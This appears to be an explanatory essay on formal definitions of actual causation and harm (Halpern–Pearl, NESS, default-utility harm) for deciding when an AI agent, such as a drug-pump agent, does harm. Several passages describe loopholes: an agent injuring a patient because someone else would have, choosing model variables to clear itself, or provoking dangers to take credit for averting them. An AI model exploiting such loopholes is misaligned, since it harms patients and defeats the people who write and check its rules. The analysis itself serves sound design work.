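# Computing causal responsibility to decide when an AI agent does harm

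## What has to be decided: five cases and the basic concepts

Causal responsibility is the relation between an agent and an outcome that the agent brought about. Courts assess it when they decide who pays for an accident, and hospitals assess it when they review a death on a ward. Since 2001, when Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition based on equations, computer scientists and philosophers have been able to compute it from a mathematical description of what happened. More recently, some have used these methods to decide whether a machine that acts by itself has done harm.

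The question has become more pressing now that developers give AI agents rules against causing harm. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending a payment or adjusting a drug pump, as well as producing text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists among unwelcome conduct any action that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world, even at a user's request. OpenAI (2025) warns in its guidelines, the Model Spec, that an assistant might cause harm simply by following instructions. Such rules depend on what "cause" means. If a patient is injured while an AI agent runs the pump, the injury may be the agent's doing, something that would have happened anyway, or something the agent merely did not prevent. A ban on causing harm has no definite meaning without a procedure for telling these cases apart.

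Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argued in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the procedure has to be formal because autonomous systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. That reason is weaker now, because a language model can act on an instruction to avoid harm even though, as Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) notes, the term is too ill-defined for traditional programming. A better reason is that other people need to be able to check the verdict. Anthropic, explaining why it relies mostly on broad principles, granted that specific rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, but warned that they can fail in situations nobody anticipated. A computed verdict has the same strengths and the same weakness. Beckers and colleagues also argue that two parties who disagree about whether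 a machine did harm cannot debate the question until they make the causal structure explicit, and this argument does not depend on what language models can do.

People ask about causal responsibility both after an event and before acting. In one example, an automated system overlooks an operable brain tumour on a scan, the patient dies, and the family and the hospital dispute whether the patient suffered harm. The facts are known by then, at least in principle, and the dispute concerns one action and one outcome. In another, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp that may hold rebels or refugees. Its software has several options and incomplete information, so it has to run the test for each option in each situation that might be the real one, and then weigh the results. Both examples come from Beckers and colleagues, who do not separate the two questions. The distinction matters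 because a verdict that looks like a harmless technicality in court can permit a harmful action when an agent uses it to choose.

### Models, contexts and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that fix how each one depends on the others and on outside factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill, which needs three equations:

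- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame each range from 0 (off) to 3 (high). The meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the remaining variables are 0 or 1. Each equation works in one direction, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left, so a stronger flame cooks the meat more, but cooking the meat some other way would not raise the flame.

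A context is an assignment of values to the outside factors. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, the equations give a gas level of 3, then a flame of 3, then well-done meat. As long as the equations contain no loops, they have exactly one solution in each context, so the model and context together determine everything that happened, as far as the chosen variables describe it. The modeller takes everything else for granted, including oxygen, which has no variable in the grill model.

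An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation. To find out what would have followed from a low flame, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leave the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame alters its effects but not its causes. The method suits questions about what would have happened because it changes one thing and keeps the rest of the history up to that point.

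*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the notation most later work uses. M is the model, u is the context, and (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ means that φ would hold in that model and context if someone set X to x.

### The but-for test

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year" is a claim about an actual cause, a particular event that brought about a particular outcome. A rule against doing harm needs claims of the second kind, since it concerns what a specific agent did to a specific patient.

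Under the oldest test, which is also the standard one in law, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred but for the event. In the notation above, X = x is a but-for cause of φ when X = x and φ both hold in (M, u), and there is some other value x′ for which (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ, where ¬ means "not". If the variables take only two values, checking this means solving the equations twice, once with the event and once without it.

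In one version of Halpern's forest fire example, an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and the forest burns only if both happen (Fire = min(Lightning, Match)). Setting either Lightning or Match to 0 prevents the fire, so each is a but-for cause. The but-for test can therefore identify more than one cause, and it provides no way to rank them.

### Five versions of one hospital case

An automated pump agent and a nurse look after the same patient. Either can give an extra dose of a drug, and one extra dose is enough to injure the patient. The variables take the values 1 (yes) and 0 (no):

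- A: the agent gives an extra dose.
- N: the nurse starts an extra dose.
- R: the agent raises an alarm, in time to stop the nurse.
- S: the agent switches off the interlock, a safety device that would block the nurse's dose.
- D: the patient suffers the injury.

The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The context sets the value of any variable that has no equation. Since D has only two values, the model cannot represent any difference in severity between one extra dose and two.

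Case 1, plain doing. The agent gives the dose and the nurse has no part in it. D = A, with A = 1.

Case 2 is preemption. The nurse will give the dose only if the agent does not. The agent gives it, so the nurse does not. The equations are N = ¬A and D = A ∨ N, with A = 1 and therefore N = 0.

In case 3, overdetermination, the agent and the nurse both give the dose at the same moment. The equation is D = A ∨ N, with A = 1 and N = 1.

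Case 4 is failing to prevent harm. The nurse starts the dose (N = 1) and the agent sounds no alarm (R = 0). The equation is D = N ∧ ¬R.

In case 5, the agent removes a protection by switching off the interlock, and the nurse's dose goes through. The equation is D = N ∧ S, with N = 1 and S = 1.

The patient ends up with the same injury every time. Here is the but-for test on the agent's conduct, with nothing added to it.

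| Case | What happened | Intervention on the agent | Result | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain doing | A = 1 | A ← 0 | D = 0 | Yes |
| 2. Preemption | A = 1, N = 0 | A ← 0, so N becomes 1 | D = 1 | No |
| 3. Overdetermination | A = 1, N = 1 | A ← 0 | D = 1 | No |
| 4. Failing to prevent | N = 1, R = 0 | R ← 1 | D = 0 | Yes |
| 5. Removing a protection | N = 1, S = 1 | S ← 0 | D = 0 | Yes |

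The "no" in case 2 is hard to accept because the only extra dose in the patient's body came from the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a clerical error leads doctors to give a terminally ill patient a fatal overdose of morphine. Her disease would have killed her anyway, but she died of the overdose. Nearly everyone who considers such examples judges the preempting event to be a cause. Beckers was among the dissenters in earlier work with Joost Vennekens.

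In Case 3, the nurse's overdose also fails the but-for test, because the agent's dose alone would have injured the patient. The test therefore counts neither overdose as a cause, even though the patient would have escaped injury if neither had been given. The Halpern–Pearl definitions, which apply the but-for test while holding chosen variables fixed, are largely an attempt to repair these two failures.

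The failures matter more before the event, when the agent is deciding what to do, than after it. Suppose a developer gave the pump agent the rule "never be a but-for cause of an injury". In case 2 the agent could give the dose without breaking the rule, provided it had correctly predicted that the nurse would otherwise do so. The rule would permit any injury that somebody else would otherwise inflict. If a second AI agent with the same rule replaced the nurse in case 3, and each agent correctly predicted the other's dose, the rule would allow both to go ahead. The drone that Beckers and colleagues describe is in much the same position. It bombs the refugees, whom the rebels in the neighbouring camp were about to kill anyway, so under the but-for test it did not cause their deaths.

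Cases 4 and 5 raise a different difficulty. The test gives the answer yes in both, as in case 1, although keeping quiet while a nurse makes a mistake and disabling the device that would have caught it seem like different conduct. Replacing ¬R with S in the equation for case 4 gives the equation for case 5, with the same actual values, so the two cases have the same structure. Any test that uses only the equations and the actual values, however refined, must therefore give the same result for both, unless it attaches some meaning to the labels 0 and 1. The cases differ because S = 1 is something the agent did and R = 0 is something it left undone, a distinction missing from the equations. Several theorists therefore add information about which values are normal or default, though this strategy has its own critics.

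The "yes" in case 4 also extends easily to other people. If a visitor in the room could have called out in time, and V stands for the visitor's shout, then D = N ∧ ¬R ∧ ¬V. The visitor's silence now passes the test too, as would the silence of anyone else within earshot.

Some philosophers would deny that the agent causes anything in case 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Armstrong, for whom omissions are no part of "the real driving force in nature". Others say something similar about case 5, an example of what philosophers call double prevention, in which the agent prevents something that would have prevented the injury. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that many guns work this way, with the trigger removing a barrier that holds back the firing mechanism, and hardly anyone wants to conclude that people who pull triggers cause no deaths. Denying causation in such cases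 is an even more serious problem for an agent with access to safety systems, because switching off a protection is one of the most damaging things it could do.

### Doing and allowing

In ordinary speech, someone who pushes a swimmer's head under water does harm, and someone who stands by with a life preserver and does not throw it allows harm. Both could have prevented the death. By this usage, case 1 is doing harm and case 4 is allowing it. Philosophers disagree about case 5, the removal of a barrier, which they have counted as doing, as allowing, as sometimes one and sometimes the other, and as a category of its own.

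Whether someone does harm or allows it does not depend on intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of a driver who runs someone over without realising it and has still killed her. A man who lets a child drown to inherit the child's fortune, by contrast, has allowed a death he intended. The distinction may not depend on movement either, though the examples here are more contested. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance by doing nothing, and a benefactor who telephones to cancel a payment may only be letting a starving child die.

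Ethical theories disagree about whether the difference between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, states the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that the moral reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. Most non-consequentialists accept this doctrine. Many consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, reject it because the victim may be equally badly off either way. James Rachels supported the rejection with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones, who planned to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. But the example does not establish this general conclusion because, as Shelly Kagan objected,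 a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large difference in another. Warren Quinn defended the doctrine by arguing that if others could injure a person whenever they stood to gain more than that person would lose, the person's body would in effect belong to the community. On his view, having a body of one's own means having a right against injury that is stronger than other people's right to aid. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn had not shown why that right should take priority over others.

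How many of the answers in the table above count as errors depends on which theory the agent's designer accepts. A designer who cares only about the difference an action makes to the outcome can accept the whole last column, including the two "no" answers, but one who accepts the doctrine cannot, because the column gives cases 1 and 4 the same answer. Anthropic's constitution leans towards the doctrine, since its chapter *Avoiding harm* treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that come about through the free actions of a third party. The nurse in cases 4 and 5 is such a third party, and the but-for test makes no allowance for that.

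Whether the doctrine applies to machines depends on what justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frances Kamm's suggestion that a prohibition based on the victim's moral status arguably applies to machines as it does to people, while one based on the agent's own point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experience. Quinn's argument is about the person who is injured, so if it is sound, the patient has the same protection against the pump agent as against the nurse.

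## Testing whether the action caused the outcome

To correct the but-for test's failures in cases 2 and 3, Halpern and Pearl remove the agent's dose while holding other variables fixed, which keeps the nurse's dose out of the comparison. The main difficulty has been deciding which variables can be held fixed, and at what values.

### The definition and its three versions

The Halpern–Pearl definition states when X = x is an actual cause of φ in a model M and context u. X can be one variable or several together. Every version has three clauses:

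- AC1: X = x and φ both hold in (M, u). An event that never happened caused nothing.
- AC2: φ depends on X = x, in a sense that differs from version to version.
- AC3: no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this clause, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would count as a cause too.

The modified version, which Halpern published in 2015, is the simplest. Its AC2 requires a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that

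(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ

We change X, freeze the variables in W at the values they actually had, solve the remaining equations and see whether the outcome disappears. We may choose W freely, and one successful choice is enough. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so every but-for cause passes. Halpern proved that every but-for cause also passes the two older versions. Cases 1, 4 and 5 therefore still get a "yes", whichever version a designer picks.

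The older versions also let us set the variables in W to values they did not actually have. Halpern and Pearl (2013) defended this in *Causes and Explanations*, a 2001 conference paper that went online in 2013, arguing that some genuine causes show up only under such changes. On its own, this would count far too many things as causes, so the original version adds a second part to AC2. With X back at its actual value and W at the chosen values, φ must still hold, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The updated version of 2005 also requires φ to hold when only some of the variables in W take the chosen values and the others behave as they normally would. The modified version doesn't need this second part, because it keeps W at its actual values. Once X returns to its actual value, nothing differs from what actually happened, so φ holds.

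The versions disagree about the forest fire when the wood is so dry that either lightning or a match alone could start it. The equation is then Fire = max(Lightning, Match), and both events occur. Under the original and updated versions, we may set Match to 0, as if nobody had dropped the match. There is then a fire if lightning strikes and none if it does not, so the lightning is a cause. By the same argument, the match is also a cause.

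The modified version does not allow this step, because Match was actually 1. The forest still burns without the lightning, so only changing both variables prevents the fire. The cause is the pair, Lightning = 1 and Match = 1, and Halpern calls each event part of a cause. He sees merit in both results. It is natural to call the lightning a cause, but only the modified version distinguishes a fire that needed one source from a fire that needed two.

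### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would otherwise have shattered it a moment later. Most people agree that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. This example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, has become a standard test for definitions of actual causation.

The simplest model has a variable for each throw, ST and BT, and one for the bottle shattering, BS. The equation is BS = ST ∨ BT. Swapping the two names leaves the model unchanged, so no test can use it to identify Suzy's throw alone as the cause. The equation has the same form as the dry-forest one, so the older versions again make both throws causes, and the modified version again makes each throw part of a cause.

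What the model lacks is the fact that people rely on, namely that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. Halpern and Pearl therefore add SH (Suzy's rock hits) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle):

- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
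| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails. In the third row we hold BH at its actual value of 0, and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. This row describes a strange situation in which Billy throws accurately, nothing is in the way, and his rock still does not hit, so it does not show what would have happened if Suzy had kept her rock. We use it to check the route that actually led to the shattering without interference from Billy's throw.

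Billy's throw makes no difference in the last row, and holding other variables at their actual values does not change this, because Suzy's rock still hits. His throw would matter only if SH were held at 0, but *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that this is not allowed, because SH was actually 1.

The older versions reach the same answers with more work. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we can suppose that Billy does not throw, so the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws. The same argument for Billy, which supposes that Suzy does not throw, passes the first half of AC2. It fails the second half because the bottle does not shatter if Billy throws, Suzy does not, and we return BH to its actual value of 0.

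A shorter way to get the right answer is to give BS separate values for "shattered as a result of Suzy's rock" and "shattered as a result of Billy's rock". In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a review for lawyers, Halpern (2018) says this borders on cheating, because the modeler must already know which rock was the cause.

### Back to the hospital

Case 2 needs no extra variables, because N already records whether the nurse acted, and its actual value is 0. If we hold N at 0 and set A to 0, the patient receives no extra dose and suffers no injury. The agent's dose is therefore a cause under all three versions, since each allows us to hold a variable at its actual value. The pump agent can no longer excuse an injury on the grounds that someone else was ready to inflict it. The same reasoning applies to the drone. The rebels did not in fact kill the refugees, and if we hold that fixed, the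 refugees live unless the drone bombs them.

Case 3 uses the same equation as the dry-forest example. Under the original and updated versions of the definition, the agent's dose and the nurse's dose are each a cause of the injury. Under the modified version, neither dose is a cause by itself, but the two together are.

An implementation of the modified version would repeat the mistake of the but-for test if it checked only whether an agent's own action is an actual cause of the injury. With two AI agents in case 3, each agent's check would return "no", because the only cause is a pair of actions and neither agent performs both. The implementation has to check whether the action is *part* of any cause. Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under his modified version. He also proved that every part of a cause under the modified version is a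 cause under the older two, so a check for parts flags only actions that the older versions also count as causes.

This check raises some false alarms. The following hospital case has the same structure as an example in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020). A pump has two lines. Line 1 injures the patient if its valve is open and the selector points to it. Line 2 has no valve and injures the patient whenever the selector points to it. The agent opens the valve on line 1, but the selector points to line 2, and the drug flows through line 2. Closing the valve alone would not have spared the patient, and neither would turning the selector to line 1 alone, but doing both would have. Under the modified version, the open valve and the selector's position together are therefore a cause, and the open valve is part of it even though no drug passed through that valve. For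 a rule meant to prevent injuries, an occasional false alarm of this kind is probably better than letting two agents injure a patient together.

### Counterexamples

Hopkins and Pearl soon found a counterexample to the original version. Someone loads the first gunman's gun, but that gunman does not fire. The second gunman loads his own gun, fires and kills the prisoner, so Death = (Load ∧ Fire1) ∨ Fire2. The original version lets us suppose that the first gunman fires and the second does not. Death then depends on the loading, so loading a gun that nobody fired counts as a cause of death. The updated version requires that the prisoner also die when only part of the supposition holds. He would live if the second gunman did not fire and the first behaved as he actually did, so the loading is not a cause. The modified version avoids the problem by not allowing us to suppose that the first gunman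 fires.

Critics soon found problems with the updated version too. Weslake described a lamp with three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights when at least two switches match. Suppose the first is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The lamp is on because the other two match, and the first switch seems irrelevant. Yet the updated version counts the first switch as a cause, because if the second switch were moved to 1, moving the first to 0 would turn the lamp off.

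Livengood found a similarly odd result in elections. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted for B did not cause A's victory. But if a third candidate runs and gets no votes, B's two voters count as causes. This is because we may imagine eight of A's supporters voting for the third candidate instead, and then A and the third candidate would tie if one of B's voters also switched to the third candidate. The modified version gives the expected answer for the lamp and for B's two voters because it does not let us imagine switch positions and votes that never occurred.

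An example due to Hiddleston and Hitchcock poses a more serious problem. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, and both conditions hold. Most people say that the antidote did not cause the survival. But, as with cases 4 and 5, this example and case 3 have the same equations and actual values, so a test that uses only these cannot give the intuitive answer for both the antidote and the nurse's dose. Under the older versions the antidote is a cause, and under the modified version it is part of one.

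In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) prefers to solve this by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, rather than by adding information about which situations are normal. The variable's actual value is 0, meaning no poison was neutralised, and the antidote is no longer a cause once the model includes this variable.

All three versions give the wrong answer in another bodyguard story, due to Hitchcock. This time the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote. Perhaps the assassin wants to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poisoning fixed and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, even though the victim would never have been in danger without it. A machine credited with causing good outcomes could exploit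 this by provoking dangers and then averting them.

Halpern knows of "no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the 'right' one", and thinks the best one can hope for is to show that it is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still ranks the Halpern–Pearl proposals as the most influential account of actual causation, and describes a continuing cycle of new definitions and counterexamples.

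The cycle persists partly because researchers often reject a definition for giving one wrong answer in a standard example. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) examines a rival family of definitions by Andreas and Günther. They rely heavily on two such examples: a preemption much like case 2, where they expect to find a cause, and a switch, where they expect to find none. The paper also notes that one might prefer a more systematic foundation than such intuitions. Someone writing a rule for a machine can manage without a proof, but should then test the chosen definition on the situations the machine is likely to meet, because a definition that handles the standard examples may still fail in those situations.

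### The NESS test

Lawyers have their own test for cases of overdetermination, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s from work by Hart and Honoré. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. In case 3, the agent's dose is enough to injure the patient, and without any dose the patient would not be injured, so the agent's dose is a cause. The same reasoning makes the nurse's dose a cause. In neither case does the test require imagining that the other dose was not given.

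Halpern's review objects that Wright never says what "enough" means. In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together seem to be enough for Pamela's death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that the set is enough without that condition, since Pamela ends up dead whether or not she is still alive at that moment. If we do need to add conditions, he sees no place to stop, since we might also have to add that Pamela is not immune to the poison and that nobody gives her an antidote.

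Beckers answers the objection by defining sufficiency with the equations of a causal model. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation produces it whatever values the other variables take. An event is a direct cause if some set of actual values is sufficient with the event but not without it. An event can also cause an outcome through a chain of direct causes. In Pamela's case, the equations are Death = Shot ∨ (Poison ∧ Alive) and Alive = ¬Shot. Alive is actually 0, so Claire's poison is not needed in any sufficient set of actual values, and only David's shot caused Pamela's death. This result requires the model to include Alive, because otherwise the equation would be Death = Shot ∨ Poison and Claire's act would again be a cause.

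Ch不ains of direct causes can make an agent a cause of harm whichever option it chooses. Suppose that in case 2 the agent withholds the dose. The nurse then gives it, and the patient is injured. Withholding the dose is a direct cause of the nurse's dose, which is a direct cause of the injury, so by the NESS test the agent caused the injury. If the agent gives the dose, it causes the injury too. A rule against causing injury would therefore forbid both options. Beckers calls the parallel result for Suzy unacceptable. If she did not throw, her not throwing would be a cause of the bottle shattering, because it allowed Billy's rock to hit the bottle.

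His solution, the Counterfactual NESS definition, also compares the routes by which an event and its alternative lead to the outcome. An event is a cause if it leads to the outcome along some route, and if an alternative to it would not have led to the same outcome along that route or any part of it. Giving the dose injures the patient directly. Withholding it would injure the patient only through N, the nurse's dose, which is not part of the direct route, so giving the dose is a cause. Withholding the dose leads to the injury through N. Giving it would have led to the injury directly, and the direct route counts as part of the route through N because it contains no variable that the longer route lacks. Withholding is therefore not a cause, so the agent again has a permissible option.

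The comparison also corrects the definition Beckers proposed earlier with Vennekens. That definition counts an action as a cause only if the alternative would not have led to the outcome by any route, so it excludes the preempting dose in case 2.

The Halpern–Pearl versions also avoid the dilemma. If the agent withholds the dose and the nurse gives it, no permitted change makes the injury depend on what the agent did. But Beckers's definition has two practical advantages over the modified version. It counts each dose in case 3 as a whole cause, so a designer doesn't have to remember to check for parts of causes, and it doesn't count the open valve on the unused line as a cause. It does no better with the bodyguard who provokes the poisoning, because it still counts the antidote as a cause of survival.

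*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that Beckers extended his approach in 2025 to models whose equations do not fix a single result, but its own framework uses Halpern's modified version.

### Choosing the variables

Every definition so far takes the model as given, and changing the model can reverse the answer. In another of Hall's examples, an engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, and the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. If a single variable records which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival under any of the three Halpern–Pearl versions. If separate variables record whether it went left and whether it went right, flipping the switch is a cause under all three. This is because we can hold "went left"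 at its actual value of 0 and suppose the switch was not flipped, which leaves the train on neither track, so it never arrives.

In case 3, who is to blame can depend on the choice of variables. Following one of Halpern's variations on the forest fire, we can add a variable X for "the agent's dose acts alone", with X = A ∧ ¬N, and rewrite the equation for the injury as D = N ∨ X. The patient's outcome is the same as before for every combination of doses. X is actually 0, and if we hold it there and remove the nurse's dose, there is no injury, so the nurse's dose is now a cause by itself. AC3 then removes the agent's dose from the pair, and the agent's dose is no longer part of a cause. Someone who wanted to clear the nurse could instead add a variable for "the nurse's dose acts alone". The original and updated versions give the same results, as does Counterfactual NESS, so switching to one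 of those definitions doesn't avoid the problem.

Removing a variable can distort the result just as much. If we drop N from case 2 and treat the nurse as background, the patient is injured whatever the agent does, so the agent's dose does not count as a cause under any test.

Halpern regards this sensitivity as a feature, because someone who adds a variable for one of the two sources of a fire is interested in whether that source was responsible, and the answer reflects that interest. In the journal version of *Causes and Explanations*, he and Pearl granted that some might see the dependence on detail as a deficiency, but preferred to conclude that the internal structure of a process matters to causal judgement. That is reasonable when an analyst is trying to understand an accident, but less reassuring when whoever builds the model wants a particular agent cleared, or when the agent itself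 builds the model.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, discuss how a causal model can be defended or challenged. They regard the choice of variables as partly subjective, but not the equations, because the world determines how the chosen variables depend on one another. For preemption, they advise including a variable whose value depends on which event was the real cause. In the rock-throwing example, that variable is BH, which records whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. Lawyers use the same approach when they show which side of a body a bullet entered.

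They also suggest looking at the routes from cause to effect. Adding steps along an existing route, such as a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire, should not change the answer. Adding the variables SH and BH does change it, because they open a new route, by which Suzy's throw keeps Billy's rock from hitting.

The range of values each variable can take needs the same care. Suppose that two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant in a river, and that 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. The larger discharge is a cause under all three versions, and the smaller one is not a cause under the modified version. Under the older versions, the smaller discharge is a cause only if the model allows the other company to dump an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, because the 60 kilograms would then be needed to kill the fish. For a similar case of Wright's, Halpern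 proposes that the range should match the options the defendant had. The variable would have two values if the defendant could only press a switch, and the whole range if the defendant could control the flow. An agent that can set a pump to any dose should therefore have a dose variable with more than two values.

Adding detail to a model may never settle whether an event caused an outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock thought that an answer that stayed the same as more variables were added would be a strong reason to accept a model, and asked whether the answer could keep changing forever. Halpern's 2014 paper shows that it can under the updated version, even if every addition preserves all the relations among the old variables. He turns a non-cause into a cause by adding a variable that is normally 1 and makes the outcome disappear only when both it and the event are 0. Adding another variable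 makes the event a non-cause again, and the process can be repeated.

The modified version rules out this construction because the new variable is actually 1, so we may not hold it at 0. Halpern doubts that such reversals matter much in practice, since most overlooked features are relevant only in very unusual circumstances. He proves that adding new variables cannot turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause if we refuse to consider abnormal values of those variables.

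The most useful advice for case 3 is Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against including variables whose values are logically related. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" cannot both be in a model, because nobody could make her say it loudly without making her say it. Halpern adds that including a variable commits the modeller to being able to intervene on it. The variable X, "the agent's dose acts alone", fails this requirement if it just means "the agent gave a dose and the nurse did not", since nobody could then change X without changing one of the doses. X meets the requirement if, for example, the pump has a channel for the agent's drug that shuts whenever the nurse's drug is flowing. But in that pump the agent's drug never reached the patient, so the nurse's dose preempted the agent's, and the verdict that the agent's dose is not a cause is correct.

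## Deciding whether what was caused is a harm

A causal test shows what an action brought about, good or bad. The pump agent's ordinary doses cause pain relief and a needle mark, but nobody would say they harm the patient. To call a result a harm, we have to compare how well off the person is with a baseline. The two formal definitions of harm from 2022 differ mainly in the baseline they use.

### Worse off than otherwise

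Philosophers usually start from the counterfactual comparative account. In its standard form, which Carlson (2018) sets out, an event harms someone overall exactly when that person would have fared better without it. The needle mark hurts for a moment but comes with a larger good, so it is not a harm overall. The account is essentially the but-for test applied to well-being, so it also misses harms that a backup cause would have produced anyway.

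Ben Bradley raised two objections to the comparative account in 2012. The first is preemption. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. The second is failure to benefit. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, though Batman seems only to have failed to benefit him. Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

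Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, instead accepts that Batman harmed Robin, at least if Batman really would have given him the clubs. Hanna argues that the Joker harmed Robin a little by preventing the gift, and that he did so only by changing Batman's mind. The Joker's act and Batman's change of mind affect Robin in the same way, so if one harmed him, the other did too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they tend to call an act harmful only when they also think it wrong. To handle preemption, he distinguishes overall harm from harm in some respect.

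This position is coherent for a philosopher who thinks that some harms matter very little, but it works badly as a rule for a machine. An agent would break the rule by withdrawing a favour it had been about to do. Yet in case 2, where the nurse stands ready to give the same overdose, the agent could injure the patient without doing any overall harm.

### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues keep the comparison but make two changes. They use actual causation instead of the but-for test to handle preemption. They also add a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could expect, to handle the golf clubs example. Utility is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good an outcome is for that person.

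Beckers and colleagues test for causation with a contrastive form of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which specifies both what happened and what would have happened instead. X = x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if setting X to x′, while holding some chosen variables at their actual values, gives o′. Northcott had already analysed harm contrastively in *Harm and Causation* (2015), and Beckers and colleagues say their own definition is close to one Bontly proposed in 2016.

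Let o be the actual outcome, U(o) its utility and d the default utility. X = x harms the person if H1 and H2 hold for some alternative x′, and strictly harms the person if H3 holds for that alternative as well:

- H1: U(o) < d. The person ends up below the default.
- H2: X = x rather than x′ causes o rather than some outcome o′, and U(o) < U(o′).
- H3: U(o) ≤ U(o″), where o″ is the outcome of setting X to x′ with nothing held fixed. The alternative would not really have left the person worse off.

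Batman's heart attack has the same structure as Suzy's throw at the bottle:

- Heart stops = Heart attack
- Killed by cannonball = Cannonball hits ∧ ¬Heart stops
- Dead = Heart stops ∨ Killed by cannonball

"Killed by cannonball" is actually 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. He prefers living, so H2 holds, and if the default is that he is alive, H1 holds too. H3 also holds, because without the heart attack he would still have died, which is no worse than what actually happened. The heart attack therefore strictly harmed him.

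In the golf clubs example, H2 holds, as it does on the comparative account. But H1 fails if the default is that Robin has no clubs, and nothing in the story entitles him to expect any. If instead Batman were a professional golfer who had bought Robin, his long-serving caddy, a set at the start of every season, Robin could expect the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a waiter whom Batman decides not to tip. The equations and utilities are the same wherever this happens, but the default depends on the country. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always receive them, the default includes the tip, so Batman harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, he does not.

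There is no general recipe for choosing the default d, and Beckers and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage. It lets them explain some real disputes as disagreements about the default. When the family and the hospital argue about the brain tumour that an automated system missed, the family's default is the outcome that a human diagnosis would probably have given. The hospital's default is the outcome that patients can expect from a system that is more accurate than people overall. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may also disagree about the default.

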